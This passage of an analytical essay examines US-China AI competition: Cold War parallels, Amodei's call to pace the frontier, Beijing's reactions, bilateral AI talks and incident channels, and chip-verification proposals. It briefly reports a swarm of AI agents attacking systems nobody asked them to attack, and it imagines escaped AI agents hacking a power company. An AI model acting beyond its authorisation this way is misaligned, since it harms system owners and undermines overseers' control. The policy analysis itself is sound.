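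According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists later said that the possibility of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance before safety. The Soviets were racing against a programme the Americans had given up, while the Americans failed to see how large the Soviet one was. Underestimating it prevented a race, because the United States saw no need to restart its own weapons work, but the accident still happened.

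These cases don't show whether governments overestimate or underestimate their rivals more often. Overestimates usually come to light because the missiles can eventually be counted, but a secret programme that ended without a defector or an accident might still be unknown.

### Where the comparisons break down for software

An ICBM of the 1950s needed a launch site large enough to see in a satellite photograph, so a few satellite missions could settle an argument that had lasted four years. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing, and a state that adapts an open-weight model may not need a new building. AI may have no equivalent of September 1961, when new images cut the estimate of Soviet ICBMs within weeks.

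Counts also matter less for AI models than for missiles. In 1961 it mattered a great deal whether the Soviets had 4 missiles or 200, because they had to build each one. A developer that has trained one model can copy it to as many machines as it can afford to run. The quality of the best model matters more, and analysts could misjudge it even if they had located every data centre. However, outsiders can download and test many Chinese models, which establishes a minimum for what China can do. Americans could not test Soviet missiles, so analysts in 1959 had to guess at the Soviet minimum.

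The biological weapons programme is a closer match in some ways, since it involved small teams inside apparently civilian institutes. But a treaty had banned that work, so evidence of a weapons laboratory was evidence of cheating. No treaty bans training a large model, and a secret Chinese programme could use the same chips and employ similar people as an ordinary commercial one.

States also have difficulty showing that their AI is defensive. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. A model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. If two countries bought such a model for protection, each would have reason to worry about the other's.

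The racing models may also fit software poorly. They assume a single finish line and a prize that only the winner gets. So far, AI developers have released a series of models, and rivals have matched many of them within months, helped by published research, open weights and distillation. If that continues, coming second is a smaller loss than the racing models assume, and developers have less reason to sacrifice safety. The assumption of a single prize would be much more realistic if one system could do AI research well enough to pull far ahead of all the others.

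## How fear of the other side shapes policy in Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the head of a leading American company asked the whole AI industry to slow down, and how bad it would be to come second became a practical question. He had to say what China would do during a slowdown, and people in Washington and Beijing disputed his answer.

### How much of its lead America can spend

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published online on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI is doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work among its staff,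 that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks competition with China limits how much AI companies in democracies can slow down. He wrote that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will "pull ahead". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a commentary on his essay, quotes his warning that those projects could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

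Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. But Chinese models trail the best American ones by only six to eight months in general ability and about four months in cyber. If American companies slowed down until China caught up, they would gain less than a year, so his plan depends on widening the lead or persuading China to slow down too.

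Each month of delay might shrink the American lead by less than a month, though. Chinese developers have probably learned from American models' answers, and they will have less to learn if those models improve more slowly. *America First*, an August 2026 newsletter essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that people who fear China will overtake the United States sometimes make other claims about Chinese progress that don't fit that fear.

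President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the US lead in AI. On 14 September he said the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. In a post that Mint (2026) quotes, he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that made only China happy. Members of his cabinet had already expressed both confidence and alarm. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* played clips in June of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race.

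Amodei would like both countries to slow down, as in the Stag Hunt, but is reluctant to do so because he doubts that China would. Trump talks like a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who wants to win whatever the rival does. Better information about China could therefore change Amodei's advice, but it would matter much less to Trump if he means what he says. The slogan may overstate Trump's position, since he agreed to talks with China on AI less than two weeks later.

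### How large a lead would be enough

Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, heard versions of Amodei's argument on a trip to Washington. Several people told her that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. In her December essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, she concludes from American policy that the unstated answer is "the larger, the better". Without a target, no lead is ever large enough, so people can always use "get ahead first" to argue against regulating the pace.

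Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, also asks what a lead in AI would consist of, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. He thinks an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, such as attacking networks whose owners cannot detect the attack.

Qian thinks Washington's fear rests partly on Chinese advantages that are weaker than they look. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that can't make up for its lack of advanced chips. Chinese-language content makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web, and developers in both countries largely train their models on the same, mostly Western, internet.

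Her point about chips is strong, but her objection that China has less electricity per person hardly matters if the government wants to supply a few data centres. She also cites an estimate that partly undermines her case. It puts post-training at about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and projects 55 percent by late 2026. By Zhipu's account, GLM-5.3's jump in cyber skills came from post-training, so a model can improve rapidly in one dangerous field while its general scores remain reassuring.

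A government also has to plan for capabilities it cannot see. If China had a secret model better than its public ones and American officials learned of it late, China might have an advantage until they could respond. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told a Senate committee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead, and said the country must not repeat the mistake.

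This argument could produce the number Qian asked for. Suppose China has a secret model three months ahead of its public ones, American agencies need two months to discover it, and American companies need six more months to return to full speed.

1. If the companies had stopped completely, the gap would close by a month every month. They would need a reserve of 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 months to avoid falling behind.
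2. If they had only halved their speed, the gap would close half as fast, and they would need 3 + 4 = 7 months.
3. If they had halved their speed but kept their chips and staff ready, so that they could recover in two months instead of six, they would need 3 + 2 = 5 months.

Only the lead beyond this reserve can be used to slow down. At half speed, a general lead of six to eight months would leave almost nothing in the second case and one to three months in the third. These numbers are invented, but officials could estimate each one and defend the result. Qian's criticism applies to anyone who wants a larger lead but won't make and defend these estimates.

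A larger American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This risk is speculative, but a government that prepares only for hidden Chinese progress would overlook it.

### The American model that Beijing cannot inspect

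The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the journal of China's internet regulator published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. His ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a point at which AI is greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws and the development of malware. He doesn't claim that anyone has used either model against China. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) adds that he doesn't mention China's own use of AI for hacking.

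Cyber is the second of six risks on Chen's list. The first is the risk to "political security", which includes the party's hold on power. He fears that hostile forces will use AI to spread political rumours cheaply and in large numbers. The other four risks are espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls and monopolies, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and the effect of AI on military operations.

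Chen has good reason to worry about the cyber skills of American models, but he probably has to judge them from published test results. American officials can test GLM-5.3 themselves, so in this respect Washington can learn more about China's best public models than Beijing can about the best American ones. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that Chinese officials privately feared someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. Private fears are hard to verify, but Chen publicly expressed a similar one a month later.

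The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story that Mint carried, that Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and "pushed domestic companies to match the technology". If that is right, it is a clear example of the security dilemma, because Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview for defensive work and the Chinese government responded by wanting an equivalent.

It would also be a case of state direction, and one closer to national security than the pressure on DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. But the story doesn't say which officials pushed, which companies they spoke to or what they asked for. It reports that Zhipu said in August it had matched Mythos. But Zhipu also had commercial reasons to improve its model's cyber skills, so the order of events doesn't show that it was following an instruction.

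Chinese companies are not slowing down. In July, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, which is the development that worries Amodei. Tang also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research on how AI makes decisions. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories told the Journal that an existential threat seemed distant. Qian suggested that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are further ahead.

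Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, at least in public. The internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, and its 2026 framework, which is guidance rather than law, calls loss of control a core risk. In July, Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control, then objected to "placing one country's security over that of others".

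### The charge that the "China threat" is manufactured

Beijing often presents American fear as a pretext. Asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

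People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) had made the charge in more detail in June. It draws on an investigation by the journalist Taylor Lorenz, published in Wired in early May. According to People's Daily, Lorenz found that the non-profit Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to recruit social media influencers, who were to promote American AI at first and later warn about China. The non-profit has links to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

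The marketers offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, though People's Daily first describes the $5,000 as an offer and later as a payment. In one sample script, the speaker worries that China could get her children's personal data and ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!" Some influencers did not tell viewers who was behind the campaign.

People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper and has an obvious interest in the story, but its account is specific and names a reporter whose work readers can check. If the account is accurate, people who profit from AI have paid to spread fear of China. People's Daily goes further and treats the campaign as an extension of an official American narrative, in which it includes the intelligence agencies' threat assessment and NIST's tests of Chinese models. It offers no evidence that the agencies and the marketers worked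 together. NIST's tests also found Chinese models to be months behind, which makes them an unlikely way to manufacture a threat.

American companies do not all use fear of China to argue for the same policies. Opponents of regulation can say that rules would let China win. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, wants more regulation and tighter chip controls, and argued in May that democracies mainly have to avoid wasting an advantage they already hold. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make Chinese progress less real.

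### How far the two fears match

Trump believes a slowdown would help China, and the Global Times says supporters of one want to contain China. Both governments worry about AI-assisted attacks on their infrastructure and want their own companies to be ahead. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, each wants to make sure the other can't gain control over technology its own country depends on.

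Washington and Beijing are still in quite different positions. The United States has the lead and uses it to restrict China's access to chips. China can retaliate with controls on critical minerals, but it has no comparable hold over American computing power. American agencies have accused particular Chinese companies of distillation, while Chen warned about two American models without alleging any attack. Chen's first concern, the security of party rule, has no close American equivalent.

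Fear is easier to study in Washington than in Beijing because American officials, companies and critics disagree in public. Few people in China are likely to publish a sharp critique of the head of the secret police. The Chinese leadership may therefore look more united than it is, and American officials who assume it is united could miss people there who would welcome restraint.

### What the dialogue has produced

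American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, which the Chinese side called "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said the leaders had also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

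The channel could help if American AI agents escaped control and broke into a Chinese power company, for example. An American official could call quickly, explain that nobody had ordered the attack and list the internet addresses the agents were using. Chinese engineers could check the addresses against their own records and block them, but they could not confirm that the attack was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would have every reason to call it an accident too. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche, who considers it unclear how either side would reassure the other in such a case.

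The governments have published few details about the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It also matters whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or only a system that is out of control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that it covered every "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small clash would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

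Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account, in which Xi says the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither version includes a way to check compliance, and an outsider who sees a drone strike usually can't tell whether a person approved it. The agreement could still give officers on both sides a reason to object to fully autonomous systems.

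Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that both leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

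The history of the military hotline shows the risk of relying on such channels. Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new working group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before such a crisis occurs.

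Each government could at least learn from regular talks how the other tests models before release, a subject Bessent had expected to discuss in November. But the talks are unlikely to reveal a secret programme.

### Checking chips and data centres

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The two countries don't trust each other, so a key part of the agreement is verification, which is meant to let each side check the other's compliance.

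In principle, inspectors could check a limit on training in three steps:

1. Each country declares its advanced chips and the data centres that hold them.
2. Inspectors count the chips and compare the totals with factory output and sales.
3. They examine records of what the chips have been computing, perhaps by repeating small parts of a job to see whether the results match.

The first two steps could reveal a large undeclared stock of chips, and the third could reveal a banned training run at a declared site. The third is also the most intrusive, because the records might expose commercial secrets and the inspectors could be spies.

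Small errors in the count would matter. If Huawei makes 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in a year and inspectors lose track of 10 percent, 60,000 chips are missing. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for Huawei chips, these could complete a training run on the scale of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, in about ten months. Because that is slow, inspectors with this error rate could probably rule out a hidden run much larger than Grok 4's, but not a smaller one. They would also have little chance of finding a few racks on which a military unit was adapting an open-weight model.

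Export controls may make this counting harder by pushing China towards Huawei's chips, whose sales are harder to trace from abroad. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy while it built up its own supply. The controls can therefore help preserve the American lead while making it harder to measure. Another reason Beijing might refuse inspections is that an accurate count could reveal how few chips it has, much as Khrushchev had reason to hide his shortage of missiles.

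Amodei's plan would start at home, by putting outside evaluators inside companies. They could find unreported incidents and check whether a company was keeping its promises, and Anthropic has committed to admitting them. Their reports might reassure Beijing a little if it trusted the evaluators, but evaluators inside a company would not see a separate government programme. *Akash's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, notes that Anthropic has also committed to research on verification.

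Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control agreement for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Governments could still test technical inspection methods at a few civilian data centres, which would give both sides some idea of how well the methods work before they had to rely on them.

### Better monitoring from outside

Researchers can improve the public evidence without anyone's permission. They could save PLA notices before they disappear, publish their search terms, and follow a sample of tenders to see whether the PLA awarded a contract and whether soldiers received the system. A second team could then repeat the count. This would show much more clearly which models PLA units use and how often an advertised project leads to a contract or a delivered system.

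Regular tests of new Chinese models on held-out tasks would also help, especially if testers from a third country ran them. They could give early warning of a jump in a particular field, like GLM-5.3's in cyber. Neither method would reveal a classified contract or an unreleased model.

Monitoring may also cause some of its sources to disappear. The requests used in CSET's largest study are no longer online, and if the PLA sees foreign researchers using its notices to argue for sanctions, it has a reason to publish fewer of them. Researchers can limit this risk by withholding details that identify a unit, but then fewer readers can check their work.
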